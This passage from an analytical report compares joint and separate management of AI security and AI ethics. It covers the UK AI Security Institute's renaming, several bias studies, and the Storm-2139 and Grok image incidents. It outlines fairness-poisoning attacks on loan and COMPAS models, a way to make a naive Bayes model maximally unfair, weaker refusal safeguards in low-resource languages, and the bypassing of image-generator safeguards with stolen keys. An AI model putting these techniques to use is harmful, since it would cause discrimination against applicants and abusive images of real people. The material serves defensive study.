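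### Separate methods and shared decisions

Advocates of joint management can accept most of this and reply that different methods don't require separate records or separate decisions. The expert group behind the 2010 IAEA report knew that safety and security staff had different backgrounds, secrecy rules and ways of estimating risk. It still recommended that each nuclear plant give a single management structure ultimate responsibility for both, which is the closest form of joining described earlier. One reason was that safety and security measures can conflict. For example, a barrier that delays intruders can also delay staff trying to reach a failing system or escape from it.

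Nuclear plants also show how specialists can divide a task and still work together. To protect a plant against sabotage, safety experts first identify the equipment whose failure could release radiation. Security experts then decide how to guard it against the attackers they expect. Neither group has to learn the other's whole profession, but the security plan would be poor without the safety analysis. Security assessors are also starting to use the probability-based techniques that safety engineers developed, according to the 2023 IAEA report.

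The bank's choice between its two loan models needs the same kind of cooperation. The security team can calculate that permitted rewording would make Model A decide wrongly on 40% of applications, compared with 15% for Model B. The ethics team can calculate that Model B misjudges 35% of minority applicants. Each figure requires a specialist, and each team should be free to report its own without the other's approval. But the bank can use only one model, and neither formula determines how much unfairness the bank should accept for better protection against fraud. If the security team chooses alone, it will probably choose Model B, and the ethics team may not find out until people complain.

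## The objection that a security focus pushes ethics aside

People who argue for joint management mostly assume that the joint work will continue to cover both subjects. Critics doubt this because security often has a bigger budget, stronger legal backing and more political support than ethics. Suppose the bank put one executive in charge of both kinds of risk and later told that executive to cut costs. The executive might keep the work on ethical harms that resemble crime, such as scam messages sent through the chatbot, and drop the work on the approval gap, which involves no criminal and may cost the bank nothing.

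The UK government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, is a useful case for judging this objection. It began in 2023 with a remit covering both security and social harms. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Three claims about this change are easily confused but need separate evidence: that bias left the institute's remit, that the government then did less about bias overall, and that the new focus on security was the reason.

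### The 2023 remit

In a November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. This fitted the government's broad use of "safety". Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government has taken it to mean preventing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate.

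*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists four areas for early testing: the help models might give to criminals and weapon makers, the effects of AI on society, the strength of safeguards and cybersecurity, and loss of control. Biased outputs and systemic discrimination come under effects on society, together with privacy harms, manipulation and damage to democracy. Bias was therefore officially part of the institute's work, but only as one item in a long list under one of the four headings.

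The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two studies of bias that it had prepared for an international summit the previous November. In one, researchers repeated an earlier test of image generators on newer models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained. In the other, they wrote profiles of teenagers and had a language model recommend careers, changing only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose career advice because biased advice could affect what a person earns. The institute presented both studies as demonstrations, not robust evaluations.

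### What Peter Kyle's letter excluded and added

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release for the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. He repeated the exclusion and said his department was dealing with those matters elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme for projects tackling bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which he described as ensuring that the country adopts AI safely and responsibly. The institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks,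 fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

The letter did not limit the institute to intentional harms. Kyle warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) had reported that the institute no longer appeared to be studying AI that runs out of control. But the letter and the institute's later research show that it kept this subject.

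The claim that bias left the institute's remit is well supported, because the minister responsible said so in writing. The critics and the government disagreed about how much was lost.

### Two criticisms of the new name

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected that the security focus could push ethics aside. DSIT's 2023 policy paper had named it among the organisations whose work the tests of social effects would build on. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, gave a statement quoted in the journalist Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He accepted that national security is an essential duty of government and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", but he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He warned that this could leave "a whole range of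 harms to people and society unaddressed". The government had previously promised to tackle those harms through that institute, he said, and it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them.

Birtwistle also thought the change did not match what the public wanted, but Kyle claimed in his letter that it met public expectations. Kyle cited no survey, and neither did Birtwistle in the statement that Say reports.

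Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact similarly called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He thought security and transparency support each other and worried that large internet platforms would be left to decide what data goes into AI models.

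The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected for another reason. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was concerned about the renamed institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" might lead to AI systems being approved for military use before they were ready. Attackers can exploit flaws in these systems and extract sensitive data from them, so hasty approval could weaken national security. She wanted evaluators to be independent of their industry partnerships.

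Khlaaf's complaint is that the government might handle security badly. Her statement doesn't mention bias, and someone who cared only about protecting military systems could agree with it, so it isn't evidence that security displaced ethics.

### Had the focus always been security?

The government replied that little had changed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its launch, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank unenthusiastic about the rebranding, agreed that the institute had always focused mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats.

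This reply is partly right, because bias was never the institute's main subject. By February 2024 the institute was planning to move its research on society towards effects on people's psychology and beliefs. The AI Security Institute's index of blog posts shows that its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and safeguards. But the reply doesn't explain the career-advice study or the 2023 policy paper, and Meyer reports that the institute had also invited grant applications on bias in systems for transport and emergency services. The renaming ended a small programme that the government had publicly promised to run.

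### The institute's work after February 2025

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* was mostly wrong to predict that the institute would limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator", although it was right about bias. If a security focus left only the harms that resemble crime, the institute's later work would consist of weapons, hacking and fraud, but it covers more than that.

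The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers six areas of risk. Cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science (science that can also help someone make weapons) fit the institute's new name well. The others are autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience, which was new that year. The institute planned to track labour market disruption and people's overreliance on AI, neither of which requires an attacker. In the institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the societal resilience team lists emotional dependence on AI companions among its four priorities.

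None of the six areas is about bias. The agenda does include a plan to study whether people who ask AI models for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. But the institute's published plans no longer include studying whether career advice differs by sex or class.

The institute's grants show a similar pattern. *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the 20 grants of up to £200,000 each that the AI Security Institute announced in April 2025. They include projects on the privacy risks of smart glasses and other wearable devices, training for workers, and disinformation during security incidents. No project title mentions bias or discrimination. Applications opened in October 2024, before the renaming, so the list may reflect both old and new priorities.

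The blog index, which runs to 26 October 2026, lists many posts on cyber-attacks and on ways of controlling AI agents. It also lists posts on whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and why models flatter their users. Misinformation, the other social harm named at the launch in 2023, has therefore remained a research subject. No title since the renaming mentions bias, but this is weak evidence that work on bias has stopped, because the 2024 post containing the career-advice study was called "Our approach to evaluations", which doesn't mention bias either.

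Even ministers seem to have been unsure who was responsible for dealing with bias in AI. In January 2026 the Labour MP Florence Eshalomi asked Darren Jones, a senior cabinet minister, what he was doing about racial and gender bias in AI used by public services. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he answered that the "AI Safety Institute" and DSIT officials were working across government to build fairness into such programmes. Almost a year earlier, the institute had been renamed and had lost its role on bias.

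### What happened to the bias programmes

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was older than the institute. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, announced plans for the Challenge in June 2023 in its *Fairness Innovation Challenge call for use cases* (2023). Innovate UK, which ran the competition, required every project to end by 31 March 2025 (*Applicant Briefing Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2023). Five weeks before that deadline, Kyle told Onwurah that the Challenge was dealing with bias.

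It did produce results. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), published that December, reports that four projects shared just over £465,000 and that all of them found some bias:

- Coefficient Systems, a company, asked language models to rank CVs that were nearly identical except for the applicant's name. One model favoured women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job, and its preferences between ethnic groups also changed with the job.
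- King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. It worked less well for people with short medical records, and its training data reflected a failure to identify cardiac arrest equally well in women and men. The researchers changed the model's design and added clinical guidelines, after which its performance held steady for patients with short records.
- The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that predicts how students will do. It also tested a version of the system's dashboard that lets students see the predictions about themselves.
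- The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, examined a model that judges whether financial news is positive or negative. It found no significant gap between samples from richer and poorer parts of the world, but the model was inconsistent on real news.

The Turing researchers also found that adding a strongly positive statement or some large numbers could change the financial model's judgement. Someone could use this weakness to mislead investors, so a project on fairness uncovered a security problem. A government that cuts fairness research may lose security findings like this one as well.

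DSIT's account ends with lessons for future work but names no successor fund. Two regulators that had advised the projects, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said they would continue working on AI. In January 2026 an MP asked in a written question how the government was protecting job applicants from discrimination by AI. In *Recruitment*, the minister, Narayan (2026), pointed to guidance for employers and to a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. The centre's stated purpose is to support "secure, transparent and trustworthy AI". This could include research on bias but doesn't commit the centre to any.

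The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, about 140 times what the Challenge spent in total. This exaggerates the difference between security and ethics funding, because the institute also studies subjects such as emotional dependence, and the Challenge was never the government's only work on bias. The institute's 20 grants are a closer comparison. Together they were worth up to £4 million, more than eight times the Challenge. The institute also has political standing that the Challenge never had. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents.

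The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a parliamentary committee of MPs and peers, described the same imbalance in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). The report credits the government with important steps against some risks, "especially around national security", but calls for immediate action to protect equality, privacy and people's ability to get redress. It describes the existing law as patchy and confused.

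This evidence moderately supports the claim that government work on bias shrank. A dedicated fund ended without a named replacement, and the institute stopped covering the subject. But the regulators carried on, and the committee's findings show neglect rather than decline. Settling the question would require comparing the government's total spending and staff on AI bias before and after February 2025. Neither Birtwistle nor Kyle gave those figures.

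### Did the security focus cause the decline?

The end of the Challenge is poor evidence for this claim, because its organisers had fixed the closing date in 2023. Ministers could have renewed it and apparently didn't, but they may have had other reasons, such as a tight budget.

The Alan Turing Institute provides better evidence, because a minister explicitly asked it to move resources towards security. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, asking the institute to prioritise defence and national security. BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) reports that the institute had recently paid more attention to responsible AI and ethics. Computer Weekly quotes Kyle as saying that its "non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", and reports that his letter led to a transformation in which the institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio.

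Yet the institute had started cutting projects before Kyle wrote. Earlier that year it had announced it was closing 21 projects and reviewing five more to concentrate on fewer subjects, according to National Technology News' *Tech minister tells Turing Institute to 'shift focus towards defence and security'*. The total of 78 also doesn't show how many projects dealt with fairness. Kyle's letter probably sped up a move away from some ethics research, but it can't explain all the closures.

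Politics is another possible cause, and it is easier to see in the United States. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without adding "security". The two countries' institutes still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Meyer saw the British renaming as part of an effort to align with President Trump. Trump had recently cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, which dealt partly with civil liberties, and his administration opposed diversity programmes. Days before the Munich announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The Center for AI Policy also noted that some people associated AI safety with partisan disputes. Meyer inferred this motive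 from the timing, however, and the British government gave different reasons for not signing, including a lack of clarity on global governance.

The institute's later research fits the political explanation fairly well. If ministers had excluded bias because it has no attacker, they should also have excluded overreliance, emotional dependence and changes in the labour market, but the institute studies all of these under its new name. Along with bias, Kyle excluded freedom of speech, another politically contentious subject. So the security label may have been a convenient way to drop bias rather than the main reason for dropping it.

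The UK case therefore shows that ethical work can lose its place in a joint remit, but it is weak evidence that a security focus must displace it. Separation didn't protect ethical work either, since the Challenge had its own budget and organisers and still ended on schedule with no named successor. The regulators were better protected because they have laws to enforce regardless of what the government calls its research institute. A bank worried about crowding-out could give its ethics team similar protection, such as a protected budget and the right to take an objection to the board, whether or not the team shares an executive with security.

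## Whether attacks cause the harms that ethics teams manage

The case for managing security and ethics together begins with the claim that attacks can cause the wrongs that ethics teams try to prevent. Experiments and real incidents support this claim, but how often this happens is much harder to say. If nearly all unfair decisions and degrading images come from ordinary data and users, the bank's ethics team has little to gain from learning about attackers.

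### How poisoning can widen an approval gap

An attacker can make a model treat a group unfairly without making it much less accurate. Suppose a bank's loan model assesses 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. It approves 480 people in A (60%) and 108 in B (54%), so the approval gap is 6 percentage points. The attacker then poisons the training data, and the retrained model refuses 40 more people in B, all of whom would have repaid. Approvals in B fall to 68 (34%), and the gap grows to 26 points. But 40 extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions lower the model's accuracy by only 4 points.

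Accuracy falls even less if some of the 40 would have defaulted, because refusing them was correct. If 10 would have defaulted, the model makes 30 new mistakes but corrects 10 old ones, so accuracy falls by 2 points.

Attacks on smaller groups are easier to miss. If the attacker widens the gap only by lowering one group's approval rate, accuracy falls by at most the group's share of applicants multiplied by the increase in the gap. Here that is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. For a group that makes up 5% of applicants, the same increase would lower accuracy by at most 1 point, which a bank that watches only accuracy might attribute to chance.

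### The first fairness attacks

Two research groups developed attacks of this kind in 2020. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) used the COMPAS dataset, which records whether police rearrested 6,167 people from Broward County, Florida, within two years. COMPAS is a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and fairness researchers often test their methods on this dataset.

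Solans and colleagues compared an attacker who knew the training data and the model with one who had only similar data and had to practise on a substitute model. Both made the predictions less fair, with a more modest effect on accuracy. But once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, the less informed attacker's results became erratic, and accuracy sometimes dropped enough to reveal the attack. An attack designed for one simple kind of model worked well on some other kinds but had less effect on decision trees.

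Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggested that an attacker could profit from biased loan decisions, or could make a government agency's model look unfair in order to discredit it. One of their methods, the anchoring attack, adds records that closely resemble real people in a group but have the opposite outcome. They tried their attacks on COMPAS, on German credit records and on a survey of drug use.

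Mehrabi and colleagues also tested an older poisoning attack that aims only to reduce accuracy. It did that very well but had little effect on fairness, and Solans and colleagues found much the same. The bank's security team could therefore show that its defences preserve accuracy without knowing much about whether they preserve fairness. Filtering out unusual records might not help, because Mehrabi and colleagues chose poisoned records that would pass such a filter. They left open whether existing defences could stop fairness attacks.

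### What "Adversarial Bias" found

A more recent study, *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025), used the same three sources of data. The attacker had the whole training set and could add records to it. Chan and Tong tested four simple types of model and measured the gap between men and women. Their summary describes an attack that needs only "a small fraction" of poisoned records and largely preserves the model's performance.

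Their main results don't fit that description. In the main comparison, the attacker adds as many poisoned records as there are genuine ones, so half of the final training data is false. Across the twelve combinations of data and model, their attack widened the gap by 11 to 79 points, but it also reduced accuracy by 4 to 42 points. In all but one combination, accuracy fell by more than 18 points, a drop most banks would notice.

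Chan and Tong also tested the older anchoring attack, in which the attacker picks real people at random to imitate. They generated 100 poisoned datasets and chose either the one that kept accuracy highest or the one that made the model most unfair. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for logistic regression, a simple model that lenders have long used for credit scoring.

| Attack | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
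|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, chosen for accuracy | gap −1.3, accuracy +2.5 | gap +18.4, accuracy −5.7 | gap +15.5, accuracy −0.3 |
| Random anchoring, chosen for unfairness | gap +37.2, accuracy −6.5 | gap +38.5, accuracy −14.5 | gap +60.8, accuracy −13.4 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | gap +78.2, accuracy −23.5 | gap +78.7, accuracy −24.4 | gap +76.8, accuracy −28.1 |

The COMPAS result in the top row is the best example of an attack that would be hard to notice, because the gap grew by 15.5 points while accuracy fell by only 0.3. But the attack didn't reliably widen the gap. When Chan and Tong chose datasets for accuracy, random anchoring narrowed the gap in seven of the twelve combinations, including all four that used the credit data. An attacker who wanted a much wider gap on the credit data therefore had to accept a visible loss of accuracy.

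Chan and Tong also prove that an attacker who can add unlimited records can make a naive Bayes model as unfair as possible. This type of model scores each outcome by multiplying how common it is by how often people with that outcome belong to the applicant's group and have each of the applicant's other characteristics. The attacker adds equal numbers of records with good and bad outcomes, giving every good outcome to the favoured group and every bad one to the other group, and makes the remaining characteristics random. As the false records accumulate, income and employment lose their influence on the model's predictions, and group membership decides them. In the limit, the gap reaches 100 points, but the bank can't use this result to work out how many false records would do noticeable damage.

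These experiments show that poisoning can cause discrimination, but the attacker would have to be well placed. An ordinary applicant can't double the bank's training data, though a dishonest supplier might come close. The researchers measured accuracy on clean records, but if the bank tested its model on records from the same supplier, the test data would be poisoned too, and the model might look more accurate than it was.

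Chan and Tong say their attack is likely to go unnoticed only if nobody monitors fairness for the group concerned. The bank's ethics team, which measures the approval gap, may therefore see the first sign of such an attack.

### Safeguards that are weaker in some languages

Unequal treatment can also make attacks easier. When developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, they have far more examples in English than in a language such as Somali, and they tend to have more testers who speak English. The chatbot's safeguards may therefore work less well in Somali than in English.

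Suppose the bank tests its chatbot with 1,000 forbidden requests in each language, and the safeguard fails 10 times in English and 80 times in Somali. If 95% of customers' conversations are in English and 5% are in Somali, and forbidden requests are split the same way, the overall failure rate is 1.35%. That looks fairly close to the English rate of 1%, but the Somali rate is 8%.

For the ethics team, this is a question of equal protection. Somali speakers pay the same fees as other customers, but the chatbot treats them worse if it gives them dangerous advice or abusive replies more often. They may also find it harder to complain if the bank has few staff who speak their language.

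The 8% matters more to the security team than the average does, because attackers can choose to write in Somali and the resulting scam or abusive message may reach people who speak only English. Better safeguards in Somali would therefore also protect the bank's other customers.

The two teams could share one set of tests, broken down by language, but they might want different things from the results. The bank could equalise the failure rates by letting the English rate rise to 8%, which would be absurd from a security point of view. It could also lower the Somali rate by having the chatbot refuse far more requests in Somali, including harmless ones. That might satisfy the security team, but it would give Somali speakers a worse service, which is one of several ways a defence can itself be unfair.

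### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that it accuses of breaking into AI services to make abusive images. According to Microsoft, Phillip Misner, the head of its AI incident response team, learned in July 2024 that someone had stolen a customer's access key for an image generator and was getting round the safeguards to make sexualised images of celebrities. Misner and his colleagues revoked the key but soon found more stolen keys on an anonymous message board. Customers had left their keys exposed on a public platform.

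Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Providers often sold different levels of service at different prices. The court documents allege that the network made thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour. Many were sexually explicit, and some were violent or hateful.

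Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let it seize a website that the network depended on, and the members began to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's claims, which are still allegations, rest partly on US laws against computer intrusion. Its *Proposed Amended Complaint* says the company sued to protect "itself, its customers, and the public", so it presents the case as a defence of both its own assets and the people in the pictures.

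This case fits the argument for joint management well, because a security failure led to degrading images of people who had not consented to them. Microsoft's response also involved several kinds of staff. Its incident team cut off access, its Digital Crimes Unit investigated and sued, and the company told known victims about the images and the lawsuit.

A measure meant for openness can also help security. Microsoft attaches hidden information to the images its AI makes, mainly to help the public recognise them as AI-made, and investigators used this information to trace many of the images in this case.

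### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that users asked the chatbot's account to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

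Other estimates cover different periods or people. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an automatically written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the total at about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 probably depicted minors. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh examined one 24-hour period and found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have made about 160,000 in a day.

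Musk partly blamed attackers. In a post on 14 January, quoted in Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it*, he wrote that Grok makes images only when users ask and refuses to make anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes have unexpected results, which the company would fix immediately. He said he knew of no "naked underage images". The estimate of 23,000 doesn't directly contradict him, because it covers sexualised images, which need not show nudity.

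Hacking is a poor explanation for most of the images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says users needed only a picture and a few words. Some people may have bypassed restrictions to get the worst results, and the counts don't separate their images from the rest. But a product that makes thousands of such images an hour in response to plain requests is probably working as its maker allowed.

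The response came mainly from governments. Governments around the world had criticised the company by 6 January (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, Associated Press). Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Within days, X said it had stopped Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. The restriction covered all users, but only in places where such images are illegal, according to *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

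In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Hosting old images is different from making new ones, so the finding is weaker evidence about the restriction than it may seem. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

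Regulators have moved slowly. By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet reached provisional findings, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission is also investigating. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

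### Similar harm, different causes

In both cases, people appeared in sexual images without their consent. It probably matters little to them whether the person who made the image stole an access key or typed a request into an ordinary account, but it matters a great deal to the company. Microsoft sued the people who had misused its product, as the injured party, while in Asato's case the company that made the product is the defendant.

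Against Storm-2139, a security team could help customers protect their keys, watch for unusual use and strengthen the filters. These measures would not have prevented most of the Grok images, because the users had permission to use the chatbot and it did what they asked. Somebody at xAI or X first had to make the ethical decision that Grok shouldn't undress real people.

Ordinary use also seems to have produced far more images than the attackers did. Microsoft's court documents describe thousands of images from the whole network, while Grok made thousands in an hour. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft may not have found every image and Grok had a huge audience on X. Two incidents can't establish a general ratio, but they are evidence against the idea that a company can deal with degrading content mainly by keeping attackers out.

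If the bank keeps a shared record of risks, its entry for abusive chatbot messages should therefore list both attacks and ordinary requests as possible causes.

### How often do attacks cause harm?

Tuovinen and Halunen tried to count real attacks on AI. In November 2023, they searched six public databases, four of which collect AI incidents or flaws and two of which cover cybersecurity in general. They looked for cases that met four criteria:

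- Incident: a reliable source reports that the event really happened.
- Intrusion: someone deliberately exploited a weakness.
- Impact: the event caused harm that can be demonstrated.
- Intelligence: the weakness was in the AI part of the system, not in ordinary software around it.

Six incidents met all four criteria. Another 27 met three fully and one partly, and most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. The databases gave too little information to judge a further 8. Even if all 41 incidents had come from the AI Incident Database alone, they would have made up only about 6% of the roughly 650 it contained when Tuovinen and Halunen wrote.

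The best known of the six incidents involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and trolls set out to provoke inflammatory replies. As a result, other users saw hate speech. In two more incidents, people altered posts or videos to get them past automatic filters, so Facebook users saw false claims about COVID-19 and TikTok users saw a video of a suicide. An ethics team would recognise all three harms.

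The other three incidents have less to do with ethics. Criminals deceived a facial recognition system used by a Chinese local tax authority and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Pranksters hijacked a Twitter bot called remoteli.io by putting instructions in their messages to it. Someone slipped malicious code into software that PyTorch, a popular set of tools for building AI, depends on. This last case doesn't seem to meet the fourth criterion, since replacing a piece of code is a conventional attack, even when the victims are AI developers. The remoteli.io case seems to have caused little demonstrable harm beyond embarrassing the bot's owner.

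None of the six involved an attack that made a model's decisions discriminatory. Experiments show that poisoning training data can make a model less fair, but there was no sign in this search that anyone had done this to a real lender or employer.

### What the search probably missed

Tuovinen and Halunen suggest four reasons for the small total. Attacks on AI may have been rare. Victims may have kept quiet to protect their reputations. Reports may exist in places that the search didn't cover, such as the internal records of security firms. And the search terms may have missed relevant entries, which probably explains why the two cybersecurity databases produced nothing. They assume that all four reasons played some part. They also warn that self-driving cars are probably overrepresented, because journalists and researchers give them so much attention.

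Fairness poisoning would be particularly easy to miss. Anyone can see a video that gets past a filter, but a loan refusal from a poisoned model looks like any other refusal. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that no such attacks have happened than it would be for most other kinds of attack.

The search is also three years old, and some of its conclusions are out of date. Tuovinen and Halunen thought criminals might not yet have found good ways to make money from attacks on AI, but by the summer of 2024 Storm-2139 was allegedly selling access to hijacked image generators. That case is number 955 in the AI Incident Database, so the database has grown considerably since the search. More entries don't necessarily mean more attacks, since they may also reflect wider use of AI and more press interest.

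A new count would also have to deal with how databases sort their entries. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 955*, an automatic classifier put Storm-2139 under malicious actors and misuse, in a subcategory for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. It did not put the entry under the scheme's separate categories for discrimination and toxicity or for privacy and security. Someone who counted toxic content by category would therefore miss thousands of misogynistic images that these criminals made.

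Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria have the opposite effect. They would exclude the Grok images, however many people were harmed, because the images didn't involve an intrusion. That is right for a study of attacks, but it means the search can't measure what share of ethical harm comes from attackers.

### The data that would answer the question

To find that share, researchers would have to start from harms rather than from attacks. They could take a random sample of cases in which AI systems discriminated against people, exposed private information or produced degrading content, and investigate what caused each one, including whether anyone attacked the system and whether a safeguard was broken or missing. They would also need to record how many people suffered and how badly, because one incident like Grok's can outweigh hundreds of small ones. If a model had an unexplained approval gap, they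 would have to examine the training data for tampering.

Public databases can't supply such a sample because they contain only what people chose to report. Companies have better evidence in their complaints, security logs and internal reviews, and improved channels for reporting flaws might make more of it public. A regulator could also require companies to provide this evidence for high-risk uses such as lending.

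The bank could do a small version of this study with its own records. Suppose it finds 200 ethical harms over two years and traces 10 of them to attacks. It also finds 25 successful attacks in that period, including those 10. Attacks would then have caused only 5% of the ethical harms, but 40% of the attacks would have harmed customers in ways that concern the ethics team. The ethics team could usually leave attackers to others, but the security team would need to call the ethics team after two in every five attacks.

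## How security measures affect fairness, privacy and openness

A security measure can be unfair to people even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose the bank guards against poisoned data by discarding the 50 most unusual of the 1,000 borrower records in its training data. If 30 of those 50 describe people from a minority group that has only 100 records in the data, the group loses 30% of its records, while everyone else loses about 2%. The filter may remove poisoned records, but it also leaves the model with less data on the group it already had the least data on.

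### Seven defences and eight risks

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed research on how a defence against one risk raises or lowers others. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' name for a structured review.) They compared seven defences with eight risks:

- Security: the defences are adversarial training, removal of unusual records, watermarking (building in a hidden behaviour that identifies stolen copies of a model) and fingerprinting (recognising copies by traits the model already has). The risks are misleading inputs, poisoning and theft of the model.
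- Privacy: the defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The risks are that an attacker finds out whether someone's record was in that data, reconstructs records, infers a sensitive detail such as race, or infers a general property of the data, such as the share of women.
- Fairness: the defences are training a model to treat groups equally and giving explanations of its decisions. The risk is discrimination.

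This makes 56 pairs, including each defence with the risk it is meant to reduce. Nobody had yet studied 14 of them.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that overfitting and memorisation underlie most of the side effects. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Researchers measure memorisation of a single record by comparing models trained with and without it. If a model predicts a borrower's repayment correctly 95% of the time when her record is in the training data and 60% when it isn't, her memorisation score is 0.35. Attackers can exploit such differences to work out who was in the data. Eight factors influence overfitting and memorisation, including the amount of data, the size of the model, the number of rare cases and how close the records are to the boundary between two decisions.

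To predict how a defence will affect a risk when that combination hasn't been tested, a researcher looks for a factor that the defence changes and that affects the risk. If the factor increases the risk, the researcher predicts that the risk will get worse if the defence increases the factor and lessen if the defence reduces it. When several factors lead to conflicting predictions, the researcher has to judge which matters most, so two experts could reach different conclusions.

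Duddu and colleagues tested two predictions on US census records. The first was that fairness training would make people's records harder to reconstruct, because it reduces the differences between groups in a model's outputs, which help attackers. With 10 details per person, the attacker's error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, but with 20 or 30 details fairness training made no significant difference. The results also supported the second prediction, that explanations would reveal general properties of the training data.

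However, their method can't predict whether adversarial training or differential privacy will increase discrimination, which is what the bank most needs to know. The factor that might have helped counts rare classes, meaning output categories with few examples in the data. Defaults may be a rare class in the bank's data, but the people who default need not belong to a minority group. The bank therefore has to rely on experiments for these two defences.

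### Adversarial training and unequal accuracy

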